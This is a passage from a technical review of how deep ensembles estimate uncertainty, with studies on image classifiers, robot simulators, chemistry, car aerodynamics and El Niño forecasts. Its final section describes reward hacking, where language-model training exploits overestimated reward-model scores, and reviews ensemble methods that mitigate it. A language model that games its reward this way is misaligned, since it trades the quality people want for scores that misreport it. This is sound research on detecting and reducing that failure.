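An ensemble of five networks uses five times the computation of one, so it should perhaps be compared with a larger network. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether an ensemble has any advantage over a single network of equal accuracy, and whether the spread of its predictions adds information about unfamiliar inputs. They trained ensembles of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The unfamiliar test images belonged to the same classes as the training images but came from new collections or were artificially corrupted.

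For the question about spread, they measured a classifier's uncertainty as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities. This splits in the same way as the variance in regression:

$$1-\sum_i \bar p_i^{\,2} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\Big(1-\sum_i p_{m,i}^2\Big)}_{\text{average member uncertainty, } u} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_i (p_{m,i}-\bar p_i)^2}_{\text{spread, } v}.$$

For example, if two members assign a label probabilities of 60% and 100%, the total uncertainty is 0.32, with 0.24 from the members' own uncertainty and 0.08 from the spread between their predictions.

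As in earlier work, the spread was higher on shifted images. Abe and colleagues then compared familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, and the difference in spread nearly disappeared. It was around 1% in their main examples, and a few per cent or not statistically significant in most other cases. Some differences on artificially corrupted images were larger, but they were inconsistent across architectures.

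The consequence for detection follows from Bayes' rule. The evidence that an image is shifted is the ratio

$$\frac{p(u,v\mid\text{shifted})}{p(u,v\mid\text{familiar})} = \frac{p(u\mid\text{shifted})}{p(u\mid\text{familiar})}\times\frac{p(v\mid u,\text{shifted})}{p(v\mid u,\text{familiar})}.$$

If the spread has the same distribution in both groups once $u$ is known, the last factor is 1. The members' disagreement then adds no information about the shift beyond what their uncertainty already provides. The 2026 figures for corrupted images fit this, since both parts of the entropy rose almost in step.

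To show what a good epistemic estimate would do, Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 25 points between 0 and 5 and tested it between −5 and 5. At equal noise, its posterior variance was much higher outside the training range. The comparison is a little unfair to ensembles, because the noise in that example follows a fixed formula and carries no information about whether an input is familiar, while a classifier's average member uncertainty may well carry some. Members can become less confident where they have seen little data, and holding their average uncertainty fixed would then remove part of the epistemic signal before the spread is compared. The conversion from logits to probabilities also ties the average uncertainty to the spread, as in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues.

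For the comparison with larger networks, Abe and colleagues matched ensembles of four small networks with one wider network:

| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Four ResNet-18 networks | 94.26% | 86.10% (CIFAR-10.1) |
| One WideResNet-18-4 | 94.28% | 86.26% (CIFAR-10.1) |
| Four VGG-11 networks | 93.44% | 67.88% (CINIC-10) |
| One WideResNet-18-4 | 94.32% | 68.84% (CINIC-10) |

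The two approaches also helped on the same images. The ensemble's improvements over one ResNet-18 correlated with the wider network's at 0.81 on the ordinary test set and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. These correlations alone are weak evidence, because any better model improves most where the original did badly. Abe and colleagues therefore also measured how similar the improvements are between two matched ensembles and between two matched single networks. They found no significant difference from the similarity between an ensemble and a single network.

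Across several hundred models, ensembles performed about as well on shifted images as single networks with the same performance on ordinary images. On ImageNet, one straight line relating error on ordinary images to error on shifted images accounted for 99.5% of the variation. Ensembles that combined different architectures stayed on this line. One exception was expected calibration error on CIFAR-10.1, where ensembles did somewhat better than single networks.

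This strong result about predictive performance weakens the older comparisons as evidence for the value of disagreement in particular. The 2026 comparison does not answer it either, since all its methods used the same architecture. Abe and colleagues still describe ensembles as a reliable way to improve on a network, and point out that a single network of equal quality can be hard to train. A single network also has no members whose predictions can disagree, so it cannot replace an ensemble for someone who needs a separate epistemic estimate.

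It is less clear how far the result about spread extends. The shifted images belonged to the training classes, and some came from attempts to reproduce the original test sets, so many may have been no more unusual than the training images. The result also may not apply to regression, where the mean and variance are separate outputs with no softmax to link them. In the experiments by Pasini and colleagues, the epistemic estimate rose relative to the noise estimate when data were missing.

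Abe and colleagues also conclude that ensemble members should not be treated as true posterior samples. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues instead that an ensemble performs exact posterior averaging, with a prior chosen using the data (empirical Bayes). This may justify calling an ensemble Bayesian, but it doesn't ensure that its members disagree by the right amount, because an exact posterior average is only as informative as its prior.

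### Spread in larger networks

If a larger network can replace an ensemble, the members of an ensemble of larger networks might disagree less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts with a case where this must happen, an ensemble in which each member is the average prediction of a group of networks. Averaging shrinks the networks' individual errors but not the error they share. In the hard-frost example, groups of 100 networks would have an expected spread of only 0.0004, so they would agree almost perfectly on a prediction that is typically off by 0.64 kilowatt-hours.

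Kirsch demonstrates the effect with a toy regression on four training points and with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. He then proposes that a large network acts internally like an average over many smaller networks. In support, he shows that wider networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, disagree less.

The results for the grouped ensembles confirm the arithmetic, but the internal averaging is a hypothesis, and width alone does not produce it. Suppose a network's output at the start of training is a sum of $n$ independent random contributions, each with variance $v$. Dividing the sum by $n$ would give the output variance $v/n$, which shrinks toward zero as the network gets wider. Common ways of choosing the starting weights correspond to dividing by $\sqrt n$ instead, which keeps the variance at $v$ for any width. Any averaging in such a network would therefore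 have to develop during training.

Kirsch also extracted sub-models from large pretrained vision models, whose disagreement could replace the missing spread. A large network may contain sub-models that disagree even if its prediction is not their average. These experiments therefore do not establish that spread shrinks with model size at that scale. The direct evidence comes from much smaller models.

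Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, independently found a similar decline. They trained ensembles of ten small networks with two hidden layers, varying the width and the number of training images. On MNIST, the epistemic estimate fell as the networks grew, for any fixed training set. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with little data, where they expected it to be highest. They call this region the epistemic uncertainty hole. When they used ensembles of ResNet-18, a standard image network, with fewer than about a thousand training images, the estimate rose as data were added and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

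In the hole, the estimate also failed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles had less epistemic uncertainty about photographs of house numbers than about new CIFAR-10 images, so the detection score fell below 0.5. The same happened for small networks with a lot of data, a result Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain.

Training length may account for part of the hole. Every network was trained for the same number of passes through its data, so those trained on fewer images also received fewer updates. A barely trained classifier gives all ten classes similar probabilities, and ten such classifiers hardly disagree. But small networks trained on equally few images disagreed more, so network size must matter too.

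The expectation behind the word "hole", that epistemic uncertainty should increase with model size, is open to doubt. Fellaji and Pennerath reason that a model with more parameters can fit the data in more ways, but many settings of the parameters can give the same predictions, and very wide networks can behave like a Gaussian process whose variance does not depend on the number of weights. Larger networks were also more accurate in these experiments, so some fall in spread was probably right. A spread that falls faster than the error, as in the grouped ensembles, is worrying, but neither study measured the error against a known function.

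*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) tests the same expectations, that the estimate should fall with more data and rise with model size. Common methods failed the test, which the paper attributes to a poor approximation of the posterior. It proposes a loss that makes ensemble members disagree, which restored both patterns without harming accuracy or calibration. This is modest evidence for the method, since the loss was designed to make the estimate fall with more data.

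### Variance outputs far from the data

Tests on unfamiliar inputs usually examine the spread of the ensemble's predictions, but each network also outputs a variance at those inputs. The likelihood used in training includes the variance only at the training inputs. Elsewhere, the predicted variance depends on the network's architecture and the trend it learned at the edge of the data.

Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the output of its final layer changes at a constant rate once an input is far enough out along a straight line. If that output is the logarithm of the variance, as in Kendall and Gal's network, the variance grows or shrinks exponentially with distance. With the softplus function of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, it grows in proportion to distance or falls to its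 minimum. With units that level off for large inputs, it becomes constant. In each case, the predicted variance far out does not depend on how noisy the outcomes there are.

Averaging over an ensemble does not cancel these differences. Suppose the electricity records stop at −10 °C, where all five members have a variance output of 0.25, and beyond that point their log variances continue along different straight lines:

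| Change in log variance per degree colder | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output at −10 °C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance output at −30 °C | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 1.85 | 13.65 | 3.16 |

The aleatoric estimate at −30 °C is 3.16, more than twelve times its value at the edge of the data, and one member accounts for 86% of it. The members disagree about the noise, which is epistemic uncertainty, but the usual formula counts this disagreement as aleatoric. A high variance output on an unfamiliar input can therefore improve a detection score even though the label "aleatoric" is wrong. In another ensemble, all the lines might slope downwards.

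Classifiers with rectified linear units have a related problem, because the gaps between their logits generally keep growing with distance from the data. A gap of 10 between two labels gives the favoured one a probability of 99.995%. If all ensemble members favour the same label, both the aleatoric and the epistemic estimates approach zero far from the data. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Kristiadi and colleagues (2020) with remedying this overconfidence by putting a probability distribution over the last layer's weights.

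### Blurred brain scans

Unfamiliar inputs can also be noisier. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues applied their three programs to scans of 100 healthy adults. Each adult had one scan while lying still, one while nodding five times and one while nodding ten times. Neuroradiologists who did not know which scan was which rated the images as good, medium or bad.

Uncertainty rose as image quality fell, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.36. The difference between medium and bad scans was significant for every measure, but the difference between good and medium scans was not. Total entropy was most strongly related to quality, and the two measures of disagreement also rose as quality fell.

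Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues explain that these increases have more than one cause. Movement blurs the border of the hippocampus, so even an ideal program could not place it exactly, and aleatoric uncertainty rises. The blurred scan may also differ from the scans each program was trained on, and if it differs more for one program than for another, their outlines diverge. The image rating can't separate these two effects because the same nodding causes both.

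Two of the three programs are neural networks, while the third matches each scan to a set of labelled reference brains. They also draw on different patients, so they are not a deep ensemble, and blur may affect them in more varied ways than it would affect copies of one network. The study also did not measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. Training the programs on blurred scans with known outlines could help separate the two, because disagreement caused by unfamiliarity should then shrink, while uncertainty caused by the lost detail should remain.

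## Checks in robot simulators and scientific prediction

A robot can learn to walk in a simulator, where a fall does no damage. Engineers usually program the simulator from the laws of physics, but a neural network can also serve as the simulator if it is trained on recordings of a robot to predict the next state from the current state and action. Such a simulator tends to be least accurate where the recordings are sparse, so several control methods use an ensemble's uncertainty estimates to decide how much to rely on the simulator.

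### Planning with five simulators

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). Its simulator is an ensemble of five mean-variance networks, each trained with the Gaussian likelihood on its own bootstrap resample of the recordings. PETS chooses an action in four steps:

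1. Propose many sequences of future actions.
2. For each sequence, start 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assign each particle to one ensemble member.
3. Move every particle forward, step by step, to a random draw from its member's predicted distribution.
4. Average the reward over the particles, carry out the first action of the best sequence, and plan again from the new state.

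If each particle stays with one member throughout, the variance of the predicted states splits into the average variance within members (aleatoric) and the variance between the members' averages (epistemic). With 20 particles and five members, however, each average covers only about four particles, so random variation among them makes the epistemic part too large by about a quarter of the aleatoric part.

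PETS plans with the total uncertainty and does not separate it into epistemic and aleatoric parts. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, it needed 1/8 as much data as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), two standard methods that learn without a model of the robot. Chua and colleagues also compared four kinds of simulator. Ensembles of mean-variance networks did best on every task except the simplest. Next came single mean-variance networks, then ensembles without variance outputs, then single networks without variance outputs. The variance output therefore helped control at least as much as the ensemble disagreement did, though good control does not show that either estimate is the right size.

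### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

PETS can correct its simulator by collecting new data after each trial. Offline reinforcement learning has only a fixed set of recordings, which makes errors in the simulator more dangerous. Training searches for the policy (the rule that picks an action in each state) with the highest simulated reward, and it may find one that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. *MOPO* (2020) addresses this by subtracting a penalty from the reward $r$ at every step:

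$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ is the uncertainty about what happens after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The method has a guarantee if $u$ is large enough. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward a policy $\pi$ earns on the real robot, $\hat J(\pi)$ the total in the simulator, and $U(\pi)$ the uncertainty it accumulates there. Suppose the two totals never differ by more than $\lambda U(\pi)$. The penalised total $\hat J - \lambda U$ is then a lower bound on the real one. If $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalised total, then for any other policy $\pi$

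$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi)-\lambda U(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi)-\lambda U(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi)-2\lambda U(\pi).$$

The chosen policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the uncertainty is small.

In practice nobody has a proven bound on the simulator's error. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains that MOPO uses an ensemble heuristic instead. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes this heuristic as the largest standard deviation that any member predicts. Because it uses the members' variance outputs rather than the disagreement between them, it also penalises states that are merely noisy. The same paper reports that MOPO often falls short of expert performance even when the recordings contain it.

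The weight $\lambda$ can compensate for $u$ being wrong by the same factor in every state. If $u$ is ten times too small, a weight ten times larger gives the same penalty as a correct $u$. But if $u$ is 3 times too small in some states and 30 times too small in others, no single weight is right for both.

### A walking robot trained from recordings

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applies this approach to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Its simulator is called RWM-U, for "uncertainty-aware", and was originally named RWM-O. A shared recurrent network reads the last 32 time steps, and five small heads on top of it each predict a mean and a variance for the next state. Unlike MOPO, RWM-U computes its penalty from the spread of the five means.

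A penalty weight of 1.0 produced a policy that made the robot walk. With a weight of 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards in the learned simulator but failed on the true dynamics, where the robot often collided with things or could not walk. With a weight of 2.0 or more, the robot stood still or barely moved.

Li and colleagues then compared their method with standard offline methods on a robot arm, a humanoid and the four-legged robot, all in conventional simulators. They report that it did better across the tasks, most clearly in walking. They also collected about an hour of data (180,000 transitions) from the real robot, trained a policy on those data alone and ran it on the robot. To their knowledge, this was the first walking policy trained from recorded data using a learned simulator and run on a real robot.

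These results support the penalty as a way to keep a policy near familiar states. The recordings from the real robot came from an expert controller and contained no falls. Li and colleagues attribute much of the success on these data to their narrow range of states, which the penalty discourages the policy from leaving. The spread may only need to be larger outside that range than inside it.

They also claim that the spread "closely follows the trend of the prediction error" and that the variance output is low because the robot's motion has little randomness. They support both claims with a plot of the curves over a predicted trajectory, but report no correlation or coverage figures.

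### Checking the estimates

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested these claims on the released model and on versions rebuilt from the papers. The work is a single-author preprint and covers one robot, one gait and one data set. The data set has only 10,000 time steps, or 200 seconds of walking, and Singh took 20 non-overlapping stretches of 400 steps from it. There is no record of which data the released model was trained on, so it may have been trained on some or all of these stretches.

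Before training, the rebuilt model reproduced the release's losses and gradients exactly, so a coding mistake is unlikely to explain later differences. Singh also corrected the released evaluation code, which paired each state with the action from one step too early. That mismatch alone had raised the one-step error by 55%.

The spread ranked the errors well. Its Spearman correlation with the total error was 0.90 over predictions up to 100 steps ahead, the length that Li and colleagues use to train policies. Part of this correlation arises because errors build up over time, so even a count of the steps since the last real observation ranks them fairly well. The spread beat that count at every horizon from eight steps on. At 100 steps it also beat the size of the predicted movement, another signal that needs no extra computation, but Singh's planned test of this at 368 steps was inconclusive.

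The size of the spread was far off. The share of errors within one predicted standard deviation (one-sigma coverage) should be about 68%, but for the released model it was 16% at one step and 4.6% at 100 steps. Singh also divided the average squared error at one step by the value the spread implies, which gives 1 if the two agree:

| Ensemble of five | Stretches tested | Squared error relative to the value implied by the spread, one step |
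|---|---|---|
| Released model | 20 | 174 |
| Singh's models, shared trunk | 4 | 7.6 |
| Singh's models, trained independently | 4 | 2.6 |

The released model's factor of 174 corresponds to about 13 in standard deviations, but widening its spread by a factor of 6.6 would bring one-sigma coverage to 68%. The factors of 13 and 6.6 probably differ because a few very large errors dominate the average square. The last two rows come from two short recordings, so they give only a rough idea of the difference between the ensembles.

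A ratio above 1 can occur even when the spread is a sound epistemic estimate, because the error includes any noise in the measured state, which the spread is not supposed to cover. But noise cannot easily explain the gap between the released model's ratio of 174 and the 7.6 of Singh's model. The released model had a smaller one-step error on the same two recordings (0.085 against 0.12), so its higher ratio must come mainly from a smaller spread. More training may be one reason the spread is smaller, since it can make the heads agree more closely without removing the errors they share.

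### Shared layers and shared starting points

Each of the five ensemble members shared 89% of its parameters with the others, so their predictions could differ only in how their small heads used the same features. Li and colleagues state that their members share a trunk, and Singh measured the effect of sharing it. Training five separate networks roughly halved the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps, but the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total. When Singh matched the number of parameters, the gain was too small for the test to detect.

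The other problem is that, when making long predictions, the released evaluation code averages the five predicted states after each step and starts every member's next step from this average. The members' disagreement therefore never accumulates, although their error does.

Suppose five networks predict how far a robot has walked. They share an error of 2 mm per step, and each also has its own constant error, with a standard deviation of 1 mm per step across the networks. After 100 steps, the shared error has grown to 200 mm. If the networks start every step from the same averaged position, the standard deviation of their predictions for step 100 is only about 1 mm. If each continues from its own last prediction, the individual errors also add up and the standard deviation reaches 100 mm, but it still doesn't reflect any of the shared error.

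When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the released model's one-sigma coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. The rebuilt ensembles with a shared trunk reached 42% on 20 held-out stretches, and ensembles of three independent networks reached 48%. All three figures are well below the nominal 68%.

It is less clear how much this matters for training a policy. MOPO's guarantee needs a bound on the error at each step, not on the error accumulated since the start, so a spread that fails to accumulate can still provide that bound. Unlike the evaluation code, the released code for policy training follows one ensemble member in each simulated run, and Singh did not test it. The shortfall at one step is the stronger objection because the guarantee depends on the error at each step.

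### A loss with its minimum at zero variance

The released model's variance outputs were even further off than its spread. At one step, a member predicted a standard deviation 1,827 times smaller than the error. Li and colleagues took the low values to mean that the robot's motion had little randomness, but the way the loss is coded could also explain them.

The code draws a sample from each member's predicted distribution and penalises the squared distance from that sample to the observed outcome. Write the sample as $\mu + \sigma z$, where $z$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The average loss over many draws is

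$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu+\sigma z-y)^2\big] = (\mu-y)^2 + 2\sigma(\mu-y)\,\mathbb{E}[z] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[z^2] = (\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2.$$

The middle term vanishes because $z$ averages zero, leaving the squared error plus the variance. For any outcome and any predicted mean, this sum is smallest at $\sigma = 0$. Unlike the Gaussian likelihood, this loss has no term that favors a larger variance. If the predicted mean is off by 0.5, the average loss is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.25 with a standard deviation of zero. Averaging over noisy outcomes adds the noise variance to the loss as a constant, so the noise does not affect $\sigma$.

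Singh confirmed the derivation on artificial data whose noise varied 25-fold across the inputs. With the sampled loss, the predicted standard deviation was 22 times smaller than the true one and did not change with it. With a likelihood loss, which the released code contains but does not use for this purpose, the ratio of predicted to true noise was 0.98.

Unlike the collapse that overfitting causes, this one would happen even with unlimited data. It does not affect the policy, since the penalty uses only the spread and the code discards the variance outputs. It also seems to be rare. Singh looked at 13 public code repositories related to PETS and found one other that offers this loss, as an option.

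The released model may also differ from the one in the published experiments. Singh calculated that it would take at least 45,737 training iterations to get from the released starting point to the model's stored variance settings, while Li and colleagues list 2,500. The first author told Singh that the release differs by several revisions from the setup that trained the model.

### One factor per horizon

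The simplest correction is to multiply the spread by a fixed factor, but the right factor depends on how far ahead the model predicts. To reach 68% coverage, the released model's spread must be multiplied by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368. Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each horizon on nine of the ten recordings and tested it on the tenth.

For the released model, multiplying the predicted spread brought one-sigma coverage to within ten percentage points of 68% at every horizon. Two-sigma coverage at 100 steps was still only 84% instead of 95%. The errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, and multiplying the spread changes the width of the predicted distribution but not its shape.

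The evidence is weaker for recordings not used in training. With Singh's own models, overall coverage at 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly right, but only 72 of 180 checks, each on one stretch of recording at one horizon, met the criterion for calibration. Intervals that were too wide on some stretches offset those that were too narrow on others.

Singh trained no policies, so the reproduction does not contradict the robot results of Li and colleagues. They chose their penalty weight of 1.0 by trying several values, and a weight chosen this way can compensate for a spread that is too small by a constant factor. But the weight is specific to their ensemble. Their policies failed at half that weight and stood still at twice it, so someone who replaces the shared trunk with independent networks, which give a larger spread, would probably have to search for the weight again.

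### Atoms and molecules

Quantum-mechanical calculations can predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, but they are slow, so chemists and materials scientists train neural networks on the results as a fast substitute. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025) reviews uncertainty estimates for such models, including ensembles, mean-variance networks and the combination of the two. Users can use these estimates to decide which predictions to distrust and which arrangements of atoms to calculate next.

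Repeating one of these calculations with the same atoms in the same positions gives practically the same energy, so the noise variance is close to zero. A variance output therefore learns almost entirely the network's misfit. Under the usual formula, this counts as aleatoric uncertainty, although more calculations or a better network would reduce it.

The one exception arises because many of these networks receive only the atoms within a fixed distance of the one whose force they predict. Two atoms can have identical neighbours within that distance and still be subject to different forces because of atoms further away. No amount of data would let the network tell them apart, so the difference is aleatoric relative to its inputs. Increasing the distance would let the network learn the difference.

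Grasselli and colleagues show that many of the simpler epistemic estimates have the same form:

$$\sigma_\star^2 = \alpha^2\, \mathbf f_\star^{\top}\, \mathbf G\, \mathbf f_\star.$$

Here $\mathbf f_\star$ contains the features the model computes for a new arrangement of atoms, measured from their average over the training data, and $\mathbf G$ is essentially the inverse of the features' covariance. The formula measures how far the new arrangement lies from the training data, relative to how much those data vary in each direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have training variances of 4 and 0.25. An arrangement 2 units away along the first feature gets a value of $2^2/4 = 1$, while one 2 units away along the second gets $2^2/0.25 = 16$, so the second arrangement's standard deviation is four times as large.

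As in Young's linear ensembles, the training inputs determine how the uncertainties rank, and a single constant, here $\alpha$, sets their size. Users have to fit $\alpha$ to errors on validation data, a step Grasselli and colleagues call crucial. Changing the regularisation strength in the formula by several orders of magnitude hardly affected the result. The energies and forces themselves barely enter $\mathbf G$, so the formula cannot detect a region with plenty of data where the network fits badly.

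Fitting on held-out data does not guarantee calibration either: one of Jordahn and colleagues' large chemistry models still had a calibration error of 0.133.

### Car bodies and wings

Engineers also use networks to replace slow simulations, for example of the air flowing around a car. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, measured the coverage of three methods on this problem. The networks predict the air pressure and friction at every point of a car's surface. They trained on 3,252 Fastbacks, which have sloping rears. The tests used 100 new Fastbacks, 100 Notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and 100 Estatebacks, whose long roof ends in a steep rear.

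The five networks in the deep ensemble had no variance outputs, so their intervals came only from the spread of their predictions. Monte Carlo dropout also used only the disagreement between 20 passes through one network. The third method put a Gaussian process on top of a network and added a learned residual variance. Since the simulations contain no noise, Tangsali and colleagues describe that variance as a measure of the model's discrepancy, not of physical randomness.

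| | Gaussian process with residual variance | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, Fastbacks | 90.0% | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| After rescaling, Fastbacks | 94.9% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| After rescaling, Estatebacks | 91.1% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| Rank correlation with the error, Fastbacks | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Detection score, Notchbacks | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
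| Detection score, Estatebacks | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

No method told Notchbacks apart from Fastbacks much better than chance. Estatebacks were easier to detect, and the ensemble detected them best.

The ensemble's raw intervals were about three times too narrow. Fitting a separate multiplier for each predicted quantity on 100 other Fastbacks gave values between 2.6 and 3.4, which corrected the coverage on new Fastbacks. The Gaussian process had better raw coverage mostly because of its residual variance, since its epistemic standard deviation was only about a tenth of the total. A variance output can therefore be very useful for intervals even when the data contain no noise.

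The rescaled ensemble still had nearly correct coverage on Estatebacks, even though its typical pressure error was 35% higher than on Fastbacks and the spread of its pressure predictions was only 11% higher. This mismatch probably doesn't show in the overall coverage because coverage is also averaged over three components of friction, for which the errors grew much less.

In a second test, on air flow around wings, Tangsali and colleagues compared only the Gaussian process and dropout. Rescaling worked less well when the wings met the air at angles outside the training range, with typical errors 4.7 times the rescaled standard deviation for the Gaussian process and 2.0 times for dropout. Dropout's smaller factor is not clearly a success, because its predictions were already less accurate inside the training range.

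Engineers often need a single number, such as a car's drag, and calculating its uncertainty requires knowing how the errors at different points are correlated. If 100 points contribute equally to the drag, each with a standard deviation of 1, the sum has a standard deviation of 10 when the errors are independent and 100 when they are perfectly correlated. Computing the drag separately from each ensemble member's complete prediction gave a standard deviation 15 to 22 times as large as assuming independent errors did. But none of the methods ranked the errors in drag reliably. Tangsali and colleagues note that a bias common to all cars adds an error that no uncertainty estimate can rank.

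### El Niño in a changing climate

Climate simulations have no measurement noise either, but the future state of the ocean is still hard to predict from a few months of data because small differences grow quickly. The aleatoric estimate can therefore measure real unpredictability. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles of 100 networks to predict El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and its cold counterpart, La Niña. Each network received three months of sea temperatures, ocean heat and winds from a climate model. For each of the next 24 months, it gave probabilities for four categories from cold to warm.

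Because the task was classification, McAfee and Barnes estimated aleatoric uncertainty as the average entropy of the networks' predictions and epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the predicted probabilities across networks. They trained one ensemble on simulated data for 1850–1949, a second on 1850–2024 and a third on 1850–2098, which includes a scenario of strong warming. They tested all three on separate simulations of the whole period.

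For the years 1850–1949, the aleatoric estimate rose with the length of the forecast and was higher for forecasts that run through the northern spring, when El Niño is hard to predict. Both patterns match what climate scientists already know. Accuracy two years ahead was at least 34.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding networks to the ensemble improved the predictions until it had about 10 to 20 members.

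Under future warming, predictions became worse from the early to middle 21st century. The epistemic estimate began to rise around 2040, and it rose most for the two ensembles that had not been trained on the later climate. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the aleatoric estimate fell slightly while the errors grew, so a user who relied on it would have placed more trust in worse forecasts. This can happen when networks become more confident on unfamiliar inputs but their predictions differ.

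These results differ from those of Abe and colleagues, who found that the spread added almost nothing to the members' average uncertainty when photographs changed. In the long-range El Niño forecasts, the two estimates moved in opposite directions, so only the spread gave a warning. But McAfee and Barnes did not compare months with equal average uncertainty, so their test was not the same as that of Abe and colleagues.

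The rise in spread was a poor guide to which forecasts lost the most accuracy. The epistemic estimate increased by similar amounts whatever the state of the Pacific, but accuracy fell most for forecasts that started from La Niña. McAfee and Barnes explain that their measure equals how much the ensemble improves on its average member, not the error that remains. The training and test data also came from the same climate model. If that model misrepresents the real Pacific, all 100 networks will make the same mistake, and neither uncertainty estimate will reveal it.

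## Reward models and language models that share their training

Language models learn from heavily overlapping collections of text, so they may share mistakes just as McAfee and Barnes's 100 networks would share those of their climate model. Shared mistakes matter most when developers use one network's output to train another. To make a language model more helpful, they usually show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and train a separate network, the reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model gives every answer a score $r$. In the standard Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

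$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Developers then optimise the language model against the score. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

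Both methods select for overestimated scores as well as for quality. Suppose 16 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be too high by about 1.8 on average, or 3.2 with 1,000 answers. If the features the reward model overrates also make answers worse, more optimisation raises the score while lowering the true quality. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

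### Penalising disagreement

If several reward models overrate different answers, their disagreement could expose the errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with a large reward model in place of human judges, so they knew the "true" score of every answer. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on preference labels from the large model. The members started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

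They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose one answer scores 3 from every member, while another scores 2 from four members and 8 from the fifth. The second answer has the higher average, 3.2. But its lowest score is 2, and its variance is 5.76, so subtracting half the variance from the average leaves 0.32. The first answer stays at 3 and ranks higher under both cautious rules.

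In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the final true score over single reward models by up to about 30% when labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the plain average still led to overoptimisation, but the cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance.

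Under the variance rule, reward models can appear to disagree even when they predict the same preferences, because adding a constant to a model's scores for every answer to a prompt does not change the preferences it predicts. If one member scores two answers 1 and 3 and another scores them 11 and 13, both give the second answer an 88% chance of being preferred, yet the variance at each answer is 25. Ensembles therefore need some way to fix the constant, such as a penalty that keeps scores near zero.

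### Errors that every reward model shares

Randomly flipped labels are probably a favourable test for ensembles, because the flips have no simple pattern for all members to learn. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences for two of their three tasks and also varied the pre-training, the long first phase in which a network learns from general text. They pre-trained five networks with different seeds and samples of text, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

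On ordinary validation data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. They disagreed more about the answers that best-of-$n$ sampling selected, especially when their pre-training differed. On two tasks, a pair of reward models with different pre-training disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Models that shared the selecting model's pre-training also tended to score its choices too highly. In the earlier decomposition of a member's error, varying the pre-training moves some of the common error into the individual errors, which averaging reduces and the spread can reveal.

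On a task of summarising forum posts, answers chosen by a single reward model beat those of the original language model 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pre-training seeds raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the answers, so it may share some of their errors. A prompted language model, used as a second judge, also favoured the ensembles, but its ratings showed more overoptimisation after reinforcement learning.

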